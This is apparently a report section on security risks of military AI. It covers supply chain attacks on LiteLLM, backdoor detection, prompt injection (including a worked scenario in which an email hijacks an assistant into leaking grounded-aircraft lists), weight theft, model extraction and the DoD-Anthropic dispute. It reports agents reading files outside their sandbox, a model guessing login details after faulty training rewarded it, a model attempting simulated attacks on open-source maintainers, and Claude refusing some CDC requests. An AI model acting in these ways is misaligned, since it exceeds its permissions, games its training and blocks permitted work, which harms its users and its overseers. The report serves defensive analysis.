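Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the compromise began in May, when LiteLLM's developers accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. They removed the file but did not revoke the key. In October the attacker used it to obtain a token that controlled all of the project's code repositories. Arghire (2026) reports in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* that the attacker used stolen tokens both to submit the malicious packages and to approve them.

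The malicious version of LiteLLM stayed online for about two hours, and the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, found that the malware stole credentials by running whenever Python started, even for a program that never used LiteLLM. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

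A download count overstates the number of victims because automated systems can fetch the same package repeatedly. When Martin wrote, no organisation had publicly confirmed a resulting breach. LiteLLM still told anyone who had installed the version on an internet-connected computer to assume their credentials had been stolen and to change every key the computer could reach.

It was LiteLLM's second compromise of the year. In March the hacking group TeamPCP reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a tool for scanning software for vulnerabilities. LiteLLM's build system automatically installed a compromised copy of Trivy, and malicious code entered two LiteLLM releases, which were available for 40 minutes. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) takes its headline figure from the security company CloudSEK, which reconstructed the possible exposure and said its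 numbers needed independent verification.

A classified network cut off from the internet would have stopped this malware from sending credentials out directly. But its administrators still import software from outside, and a package imported during those two hours could have damaged or altered systems inside.

All these layers depend on processors and their built-in software. A tampered component could falsify the results of a model or of a security check running on the same machine. Congress has listed counterfeit parts among the risks that DoD's AI security policy must address, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

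### Models from rival states

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by testers. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These weaknesses are serious for a military user, but they are evidence of poor safeguards, which a careless developer in any country could produce, not of a deliberate backdoor.

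Section 1532 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 bars DoD from acquiring or using AI from DeepSeek, its Chinese investor High Flyer, and companies in China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* notes that contractors may not use these systems either. The Secretary of Defense can grant case-by-case waivers for research, training and evaluation, or for military activities that support functions such as counterterrorism. Without these waivers, DoD would struggle to study the models its adversaries use.

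Buyers who know a model's country of origin know which government could put pressure on its developer. This is useful because no test can prove that a large model is free of backdoors. The risk also depends on how the buyer runs the model. Using a service hosted in China sends users' questions there, while weights running on an isolated American server do not send anything by themselves.

A model's country of origin is weak evidence of what others have since done to its weights. The *SilentCall* experiment started from Qwen3, a Chinese family of models. The original models never issued the malicious command in the tests, and the backdoor came entirely from later fine-tuning. An American supplier could add a backdoor to an American model in the same way, or sell a product built on Chinese weights without making that clear. Enforcing a ban on models from named countries therefore requires a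 reliable record of what each model was built from.

### Defences that narrow the opportunity

**Provenance records** show where data or weights came from and who changed them. They usually include a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. If curators record a hash for every picture they select, a developer can detect when a web address whose registration has lapsed later serves a different picture. Hashes can't reveal that a page was poisoned before anyone collected it, because the recorded hash will match the poisoned version.

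Such records are central to the AI data security guidance that the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued in May 2025 with other American agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance advises organisations to use reliable sources, track where data comes from, verify hashes and digital signatures, and keep data on trusted infrastructure. These are sound precautions against tampering in storage or transit, but they cannot establish that a trusted source was honest or that its labels were correct. Section 6601 of the 2026 act directs the NSA to produce security guidance on the theft and sabotage of AI by other states.

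**Digital signatures** let a buyer check that a file came from the holder of a particular key and has not changed since it was signed. They can expose a doctored copy of a well-known model, but they protect buyers only as far as the supplier's signing process is secure. They failed in the October attack on LiteLLM because the attacker pointed the project's official release system at a lookalike repository, according to the maintainers' account reported in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)* (Neely, 2026). The system then built, signed and published the malicious version.

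**Bills of materials** list the components of a product. For an AI system, the list should name the original model, the datasets and adapters used to modify it, and the software libraries around it. Neely asks whether a company hit by a similar compromise could say which of its systems used the component and which keys it would have to change. With an accurate list, the company could answer the first part in minutes. The list does not show whether a component is malicious, and its accuracy depends on suppliers reporting their components truthfully. Section 1513 of the same act calls for security standards for AI that DoD buys, and those standards could make such lists a condition of sale.

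### Searching for a hidden backdoor

Only inspection of the model or its behaviour can find a backdoor that has passed these checks. IARPA's TrojAI programme, which began in 2020, worked on this problem. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has clean models for comparison, but in large models the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion searches for an input that switches on the hidden behaviour. It was arguably more successful but needed much more computing power.

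A method that worked on images often failed on text. Reese and colleagues regard traditional detection as obsolete for today's large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger may be an idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. The programme also found "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts a model learns by accident, such as associating cows with grass. Finding a trigger therefore does not prove sabotage, although an attacker can exploit a natural trojan like a planted one. The researchers did not find a way to remove a backdoor with certainty while preserving the model's performance.

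Microsoft's newer backdoor scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorise their training data. It prompts a model to reproduce fragments of that data, then looks for phrases that dominate the model's attention and force a predictable response. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights and reported few false alarms. The scanner needs access to the weights, so a customer cannot use it on a model available only as an online service. It works best when a backdoor's trigger leads to one fixed response, and can miss backdoors with varied outputs, such as insecure code.

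Triggers based on meaning also make detection difficult. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner's first step on a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor.

For agents, monitoring actions is more promising than searching the model's weights. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks each command before it runs and sends the most suspicious ones to a second model, which judges whether the user's request justifies them. In a test of about 10,000 commands, it caught every credential upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate commands. At that rate, an organisation whose agents issue 100,000 legitimate commands a day would face about 1,730 false alarms daily. All the malicious commands in the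 test were the same, so it does not show how well the monitor would detect varied attacks.

A monitor of this kind cannot catch a backdoor in a vehicle detector, because the detector outputs only a label, and a label falsified by a backdoor looks like an ordinary mistake. But detectors are much smaller than frontier language models, which makes trigger inversion more practical, and a military that controls the training data can train clean versions for comparison. A military that buys a detector as a finished file, without its data or training recipe, has no clean version to compare it with.

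## What can go wrong when language models read untrusted text and use tools?

A language model can carry out an enemy's instructions if they appear in something it reads, even if nobody has tampered with its training data or weights. This attack is called prompt injection, and the harm it causes depends on which files the model can open and what its tools can do.

### Why instructions and data mix

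Because the operator's rules, s, the user's request, u, and any retrieved document, d, reach a language model as one stream of text, it calculates the probability of each possible next token from all of them together:

P(next token | s, u, d, reply so far)

Markers show where each part of the input begins, and developers train models to rank the operator's rules above the user's request, and both above a document. But models learn this ranking from examples, and nothing in their computation guarantees that they follow it.

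Developers cannot simply train a model to ignore every instruction in a document, because many ordinary tasks require using those instructions. An officer may ask an assistant to fill in a form according to its guidance notes, or to list what a new order requires a unit to do. Whether the assistant should act on an instruction depends on who wrote it and what the officer wanted, and the model has to infer both from the text.

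### Jailbreaks, direct injection and indirect injection

In a jailbreak, a user tries to get a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as help with building a weapon. The harm comes from the answer itself, so disputes about jailbreaks often concern how dangerous the answer was. In 2026, a researcher claimed to have broken the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs came from elsewhere and the rest contained only general information from public sources.

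Direct prompt injection also comes from the user, but it targets the operator's instructions. A contractor with an account on a logistics assistant might type a message designed to make the assistant show another contractor's orders. In indirect prompt injection, the user is a victim. Someone else puts instructions in an email, document or web page, and the model reads them during a legitimate task.

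People use "jailbreak" and "injection" loosely, and one text can be both. The difference still matters for security, because an armed force can vet its own users, log what they type and discipline them, but it has no such control over the people who write the emails and web pages that its assistants read.

Models also resist direct attacks better than indirect ones. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's October 2026 tests, GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection, which are failure rates of 0.01% and 2.87%. The two scores come from different sets of attacks, so the exact ratio between the failure rates means little, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in the company's previous generation of models.

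### A supplier's email

Suppose a supply officer at an air base has an AI assistant that reads incoming email, searches the base's restricted files and sends messages. A supplier emails to say that a shipment of brake parts will be late. A foreign intelligence service has taken over the supplier's account and added a passage to the email telling the assistant to look up which aircraft are waiting for parts and include the list in its reply.

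The officer asks the assistant to deal with the morning's email. The assistant treats the added passage as part of the job, finds the list and sends it. The officer sees only a short note saying that the supplier has a new delivery date and that the assistant has acknowledged it.

The base's access controls worked as designed. The assistant searches with the officer's permissions, and the file server checks only whether the officer may open the list, not what prompted the request.

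The leak could happen only because the assistant read untrusted input, had access to sensitive data and could send data outside the base. If the assistant reads only messages written on the base, the attacker cannot use the supplier's account to reach it. If it cannot open the restricted files, it has no list to send. If it cannot send anything outside the base, the list may appear in a draft, but the attacker never receives it.

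Security staff have to apply each condition strictly. Internal mail counts as untrusted too, because an attacker can hijack a colleague's account. Any connection to the outside counts as a way to send data out, even one meant only for fetching web pages.

Commercial products have met all three conditions. Cross describes EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an indirect injection extract data without any action by the user. *Gemini Agent Security Risks*, a rating by the security vendor Adversa AI, finds the same combination in the default settings of Google's Gemini Agent, which reads arbitrary web pages, holds data from the user's connected apps and has a browser with unrestricted outward access. The Gemini service on GenAI.mil may have quite different settings.

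Injected instructions can cause harm even when no data can leak out. A classified network may have no route to the internet, but its analysts read captured documents, intercepted messages and foreign news, all of which an adversary can write. An instruction hidden in this material could make an assistant delete a file, change an inventory figure or leave a warning out of a summary. Officers could then act on false information.

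Even without an attacker, staff can leak data by pasting restricted material into an outside AI assistant. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that a DoD instruction in force since 8 September 2026 bans personnel from entering non-public code, configuration scripts or schematics into generative AI tools that the department neither hosts nor has approved. For approved tools used in its own software development, the department wants contracts that stop suppliers from training outside models on its data.

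### How often the attacks work

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes an early government test. CAISI used AgentDojo, a set of simulated settings from ETH Zurich in which an agent handles office files, travel bookings, chat messages or bank payments. In each scenario, a user gives the agent an ordinary task, but the data it needs contains an instruction to do something harmful. The attack succeeds if the agent carries it out. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking.

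The strongest attack already in AgentDojo worked 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks tailored to the same model. Their best attack worked on 81% of the office tasks they had not practised on, and the new attacks also succeeded in the other three settings. The 11% figure had therefore mainly measured the model's resistance to attacks that were already known.

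*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models in a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. Each entrant controlled one passage in an email, file, web page or similar source, and had to use it to make the agent take a particular harmful action. In nearly every scenario, the agent's final reply to the user also had to not reveal the action. About 3.2% of attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

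Entrants could read the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers usually know less, so Dziemian and colleagues regard the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. That bound seems too low for a military user, since an intelligence service could spend months preparing and may employ better attackers than the competition's entrants.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends that organisations compare models' resistance to attack when choosing one, because general ability was a poor guide to resistance. Having several models to choose from gives limited protection, however, because many attacks work on more than one. Attacks that beat Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model, and one family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of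 the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a developer's report on its own testing, gives newer figures. Gray Swan ran 1,804 attacks from its competitions, chosen because they worked on many models. Against Fable 5.1, 0.1% of them succeeded on a single attempt and 1.0% within 15 attempts. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant model from any other developer, with 9.2% succeeding within 15 attempts, and most of the rest were between 24% and 53%. The card dates from September 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor two months later.

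Anthropic's models did much worse against an attacker that adapts. Gray Swan's automated tool, Shade, learned to attack agents in 40 coding scenarios and then made 200 attempts at each of the same scenarios. One version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts against Claude Opus 5, while a second version, trained for longer on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93%. Few real attackers can practise on the exact situation they will face, and Anthropic calls the test highly permissive. But both versions attacked the same model, so a low success rate may only mean that the attacker was weak.

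Gray Swan has repeated its competition several times in 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another contest, a three-week bounty for attacks on agents as their makers ship them, with their safeguards and surrounding software. Reflection, one of the contest's sponsors, also has an agreement to supply AI for DoD's classified networks.

Even attacks that fail can disrupt work, which might be enough for an enemy who only wants to slow a headquarters down. *INFUSE* (2026) reports that agents in its benchmark followed planted instructions in 19.6% of runs on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed them in only 8.4% of runs, but its score for completing legitimate tasks fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when attacks were present.

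### One attempt and many

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If an attack works 1% of the time (p = 0.01), its chance of working at least once in 100 attempts (n = 100) is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Cutting the success rate to 0.1% only raises the number of attempts needed for the same chance to about 1,000.

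Several tests have measured both single and repeated attempts. CAISI tried five harmful tasks 25 times each, and VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 using a computer through its graphical display. The last column of this table shows what the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

| Test | Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
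| CAISI, five tasks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 80% within 25 | Nearly 100% |
| Graphical display, from VentureBeat | Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Nearly 100% |
| Gray Swan attacks, from Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% within 15 | 8.6% |
| Same | Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% within 15 | 5.8% |
| Same | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% within 15 | 1.5% |

The measured rates are all lower than the formula predicts, although rounding could explain the gap for Fable 5.1. The main reason is probably that some targets are much harder to attack than others. Suppose an attack always works on one target in 100 and never works on the other 99. The average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who picks a target at random and attacks it 100 times also has only a 1% chance of success. CAISI found large differences in difficulty among its five tasks.

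Real attempts also influence one another. An attacker who sees why one email failed can write a better one, which raises p. In the Gray Swan competition, successes kept growing roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that entrants were running out of ideas. But a failed attempt may alert the defenders, who can then block the sender.

The calculation changes when an attacker sends the same email to many offices. At a success rate of 0.5%, 1,000 copies would succeed five times on average, whether or not the outcomes are independent. If every office uses the same model with the same settings, an email that works on one office will tend to work on the others. Most emails sent this way would then fail everywhere, and a few would succeed almost everywhere. This is a drawback of giving a whole armed force the same assistant.

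A planted document also remains dangerous after the attacker has left, because every agent that later reads it encounters the same instructions. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agents, treats this persistence as a greater danger than the success of any single attempt. Agents with long-term memory may store a planted instruction and act on it in a later session. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) reports that four research teams demonstrated weaknesses, including poisoned memory, within ten days in July 2026.

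### Defences and what they cost

In August 2025 the security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote that no existing AI agent was secure against these attacks (quoted in Willison, 2025). Newer models are harder to hijack, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists injection significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But developers still do not expect to eliminate the problem, which *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) calls "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on".

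Training is the defence that users notice least. Google DeepMind used an automated attacker to generate realistic injections, then trained Gemini to ignore them and complete the user's task. According to IT Brief, the company said this made attacks succeed less often without much effect on ordinary work. But Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, described research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warned that a large collection of attacks may consist mostly of one attack repeated. A model trained to be suspicious may also refuse legitimate instructions in a document, or abandon a task when it finds something odd.

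Input filters inspect text before the model acts on it. In the test with the stronger version of Shade, Anthropic's filters cut the success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% of attempts to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the filters. Such filters would stop many careless attackers but few who can try 200 times. Filters also take time to run and sometimes block harmless text, such as a security bulletin that quotes an attack as a warning.

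Anthropic's strongest setting adds a second filter, which checks actions before the agent takes them. In a test of agents using a web browser, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 29 of 1,100 attempts without safeguards and in none with both filters running. But testers had developed those attacks against an older model, so the result is weak evidence of how the filters would perform against an attacker who studies them and designs an attack to match.

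Safeguards can also interfere with each other. Fable 5.1 has a filter to stop malicious users from using it for hacking, but the filter passes suspicious requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which attackers could hijack. In the test with the stronger Shade, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack happened there, with none among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Fable 5.1 may be easier to hijack than this result suggests, because the filter probably diverted the requests that looked most like attacks.

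Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task requires. The assistant that reads suppliers' mail could have access to the delivery schedule but not the list of grounded aircraft. Software can also change permissions during a task, for example by revoking the agent's ability to send messages as soon as it opens an outside document. Restricting access makes work less convenient, because an officer who needs both the mail and the list has to use two assistants. Copying text from one to the other may also transfer the injection.

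An organisation can require a person to approve an agent's actions before they happen. Harper reports that the DoD instruction on software requires this for AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functions. Approving every action is impractical, since 200 actions a day at 30 seconds each would take an officer 100 minutes, and people who approve hundreds of harmless requests tend to stop reading them. Approval is more useful when reserved for actions that are irreversible or send data outside the organisation. The approval screen should take the recipient and attachments directly from the pending message, because a hijacked agent's description of what it is about to do is unreliable, as the misleading replies in the Gray Swan competition showed.

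The most thorough defence is to design the agent so that untrusted text cannot determine which actions it takes. One model receives only the officer's request and writes a fixed plan: read the email, extract the new delivery date and enter it in the schedule. A second model reads the email, but has no tools and can return only a date. Ordinary software carries out the plan and checks that the answer is a date. The passage in the supplier's email could still produce a wrong date, but could not start a search of restricted files.

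If the plan and the software are sound, this protection works however persuasive the injected text is. Dziemian and colleagues call for such designs because some attacks work across so many models and scenarios. But these designs make the assistant less flexible. An officer could no longer tell it to do whatever an email asks, because nobody can write the plan before reading the email. Free text is also hard to handle, since a summary of the email may repeat the planted instructions, and the software must keep that summary away from any model that chooses actions.

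For restricted data, access limits and this kind of separation deserve priority over training and filters. An attack success rate measured today can rise sharply when a better attacker arrives, as it did for Opus 5, but an assistant with no access to a file cannot leak it under any attack on the model. Training and filters still help by reducing how often an organisation must rely on its other defences. On their own, they may be enough for an assistant that handles only public documents and cannot send anything.

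### Agents that exceed their authority

Agents sometimes go beyond their permissions even without an attacker. During outside testing of Claude Fable 5.1 in 2026, one of Anthropic's partners found isolated cases of the model reading files outside its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to work in. The partner then discovered that the earlier Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic regards the incident as relatively mild, but its own evaluations had not caught it.

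Training can accidentally encourage such behaviour. Anthropic found that some of its computer-use training exercises had rewarded the model for guessing login details, and that related cheating spread to other exercises. It removed the faulty exercises from later training runs.

Models differ widely in how often they exceed their authority. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. But it also reports that independent evaluators saw Astra attempt simulated attacks on the maintainers of open-source software, so a score of zero on one test does not show that a model will stay within its authority elsewhere.

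Filters that look for injected instructions cannot help in these cases, because there are none to find. Limits on access still work, since a file server can refuse a request whether it resulted from an enemy's email or from the agent's own attempt to finish a task. The server or the operating system has to enforce those limits, because a written order to stay out of a folder is only part of the model's input, and the model may not follow it.

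## How can a military's models be stolen, copied or withdrawn?

An enemy with a copy of a military model can study it and practise attacks on it in private. A military can also lose access to a model without theft, if a communications link fails, the computers are overloaded or the government falls out with the supplier. Keeping a model available can conflict with keeping it secret, because every spare copy must also be guarded.

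### Stealing the weights

Someone who steals a frontier model's weights can run the model without paying to train it, and escapes the developer's monitoring and restrictions. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited an estimate of nearly $200 million for training Google's Gemini Ultra, whereas running a model of that period cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Capable models have already leaked. One of Meta's appeared online in 2023, and the French company Mistral confirmed a leak in early 2024.

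An enemy may value a stolen military model more as a way to plan attacks against it than as a tool to use itself. With the weights of a vehicle detector, enemy engineers can compute gradients directly and test thousands of camouflage patterns before painting a truck. They can also run photographs of their own vehicles through the detector to learn which vehicles it misses even without camouflage. The theft may give only a modest advantage, though, since attacks designed on a substitute model worked nearly as well in the test by Zhang and colleagues.

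RAND lists 38 ways an attacker could gain access to a model's weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in. Some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker remote control of a device. The experts RAND interviewed broadly agreed that insiders are a major risk, but disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted no more than a few dozen, while others thought reducing access that far was unnecessary or unworkable. An attacker can also bypass strong protection of the main copy if a researcher has left another copy on a poorly guarded server.

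Large models are harder to steal because they take longer to copy. Copying one terabyte takes 11.6 days at one megabyte per second and more than three years at 10 kilobytes per second. The slower speed is still enough to send over 1,500 words of answers every second, so hardware that caps outgoing data can make theft very slow while still letting answers out. Some of RAND's experts called such caps incredibly useful, while others called them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

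A cap on data transfer does little to protect a small perception model. A 50-megabyte detector would take less than an hour and a half to copy even at the slower speed, and an enemy who recovers a crashed drone has the whole file. Engineers can encrypt the file and store the key in a tamper-resistant chip, but the processor must decrypt the weights to run the model, so a well-equipped laboratory may still recover them.

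### Copying a model through its answers

Model extraction requires no break-in. The attacker sends a model many inputs and works out its weights or abilities from the answers. A linear model, which adds up weighted pixels, shows why this is possible:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b

If the 10,000-pixel tank model described earlier reported its exact score, an attacker could recover b and all the weights in 10,001 queries. An all-black image, with every x equal to zero, reveals b, and an image with a single white pixel reveals b plus that pixel's weight. Reporting only "tank" or "not tank" makes this slower but not impossible. The attacker can start with one image from each side of the threshold, test a blend halfway between them, and keep halving the gap. Ten queries locate the threshold to within about a thousandth of the original gap.

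Deep networks rarely give up their exact weights this way. Attackers instead train a model of their own, g, to imitate the target, f, by choosing weights φ that minimise

(1/n) Σ L(g(xᵢ; φ), f(xᵢ)).

An attacker can copy a model by training another one in the ordinary way, but with the target's answers in place of correct labels. Researchers call this distillation when the aim is to reproduce the model's abilities. Even an inexact copy can help the attacker develop evasion attacks, because these often transfer between similar models.

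Defenders can limit the number of queries per account, though an attacker can get around that by using many accounts. Defenders can also make every answer take the same time, so that an attacker cannot learn about the calculation from delays. It is unclear how well extraction works against well-defended frontier models, and RAND's experts agreed that their estimates for attacks specific to AI were very uncertain. Few enemies can query a classified detector, but an enemy who captures a drone may be able to query its model without limit, even if the chip keeps the weights hidden.

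### Recovering training data

A model can also reveal the data used to train it. Models tend to fit their training examples better than similar examples they have not seen, and an attacker can use the difference to test whether a particular record was in the training set. Suppose a foreign service holds what may be a leaked American intelligence report, and has access to a language model trained on such reports. It can calculate

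log P(text | suspect model) − log P(text | reference model),

where the reference model has never seen intelligence reports. The second term corrects for stock phrases, which any model would find predictable. An unusually high score is evidence that the document is genuine. If the model has memorised a passage, typing its opening words may be enough to produce the rest.

Differential privacy limits such leaks by adding random noise during training. It guarantees that for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set of possible trained models S,

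P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ,

where δ is a very small allowance for failure. If ε is 0.1, one record can raise the probability of any outcome by only about 10%, apart from that allowance. If ε is 5, the limit is a factor of 148, which promises little. More noise gives a smaller ε but usually a less accurate model. The guarantee also covers single records, so it offers much weaker protection for a secret that appears in hundreds of reports.

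It is usually safer to keep secrets out of an assistant's weights. The assistant can retrieve a classified document when a user needs it, and the file server can check that the user is allowed to see it. This approach does not work for perception models, because a detector has to learn from the images themselves.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines five security levels (SLs) for protecting model weights, each designed to stop a more capable attacker than the last. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

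| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it demands |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls, multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, logs of sensitive access, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use weights without copying them, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
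| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware caps on output, chips that protect data during computation, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, very few trusted suppliers, protection equivalent to Top Secret, eight independent layers |

RAND offers its security levels as a guide, not a formal standard, and its experts agreed much more about the lower levels than the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others believed nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible.

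The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, which suggests that it was not yet achievable when the draft was published. The standard is meant to protect against attackers with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to it. Current AI chips do not meet the draft's requirements. For example, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor to keep their memory isolated, and commercial security designs generally do not cover physical attacks on the chip.

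*Security*, an undated talk, says that developers do not publicly state which security level they have reached and that some weights are still stored on researchers' own machines. A defence buyer therefore cannot assume that a commercial model is safe from a major intelligence service. DoD may guard its own copy on a classified network better than the developer guards the original, but a thief could steal the original instead. A Senate bill described by Vincent would require large AI contractors to report stolen weights to DoD within 72 hours.

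### Two incidents at AI companies

On 9 October 2026, US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the charge concerns intercepting conversations, and the defence asked the public to withhold judgement. Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reported that OpenAI had seen no sign of access to model weights.

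RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal to a rival some of the methods that make models better. Caps on outgoing data can't stop that kind of leak.

In the other incident, also reported in October, researchers at the security startup Cathedral said their AI agents had used third-party software to enter Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours, reaching salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations with its models. The company accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws. Cathedral said it had followed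 research standards.

Neither incident is evidence that anyone can steal a frontier model's weights. But business records could help a foreign intelligence service prepare a theft, since salary data may show which employees to approach with a bribe.

### Losing access to a model

A unit that relies on a model in a distant data centre loses it when an enemy jams its satellite link or cuts a cable. Heavy use can have a similar effect. In a simple queueing model, where requests arrive at random and a computer handles them one at a time, the average time to get an answer is

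1/(c − r),

where c is the number of requests the computer can handle per second and r the number that arrive. With a capacity of 100, the average is 0.1 seconds when 90 requests arrive each second and a full second when 99 arrive. Ten per cent more traffic has made users wait ten times as long, and above 100 the queue keeps growing. A crisis can cause that surge without any attacker, as thousands of staff turn to the same assistant at once. Reserving capacity for urgent work protects a warning system better than a general increase that routine requests soon fill.

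The operator of an online service can also replace a model without changing its name, so users may not notice, and instructions that staff tested on the old version may fail on the new one. A supplier's restrictions can block legitimate work too. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic then worked with the government and its partners to allow the agency's work.

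### The dispute between DoD and Anthropic

The best-known case of a military losing a supplier began as a disagreement over contract terms. Most of the undisputed facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). DoD had used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work, since March 2025. The terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, DoD asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

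DoD held that a supplier should not be able to veto a lawful military decision. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the model might contain hidden backdoors. He also said that the company had proposed that DoD call it in real time for exceptions to its limits, and he was concerned that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended the department on similar grounds, arguing that a supplier's control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in operations.

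Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The company also said dropping the limits would contradict its values. Amodei accepted that DoD makes military decisions, said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and offered to help DoD move to another supplier.

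Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to accept his terms, and the company refused the day before the deadline. On the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as DoD. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and DoD's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove its products. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of the designation, Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

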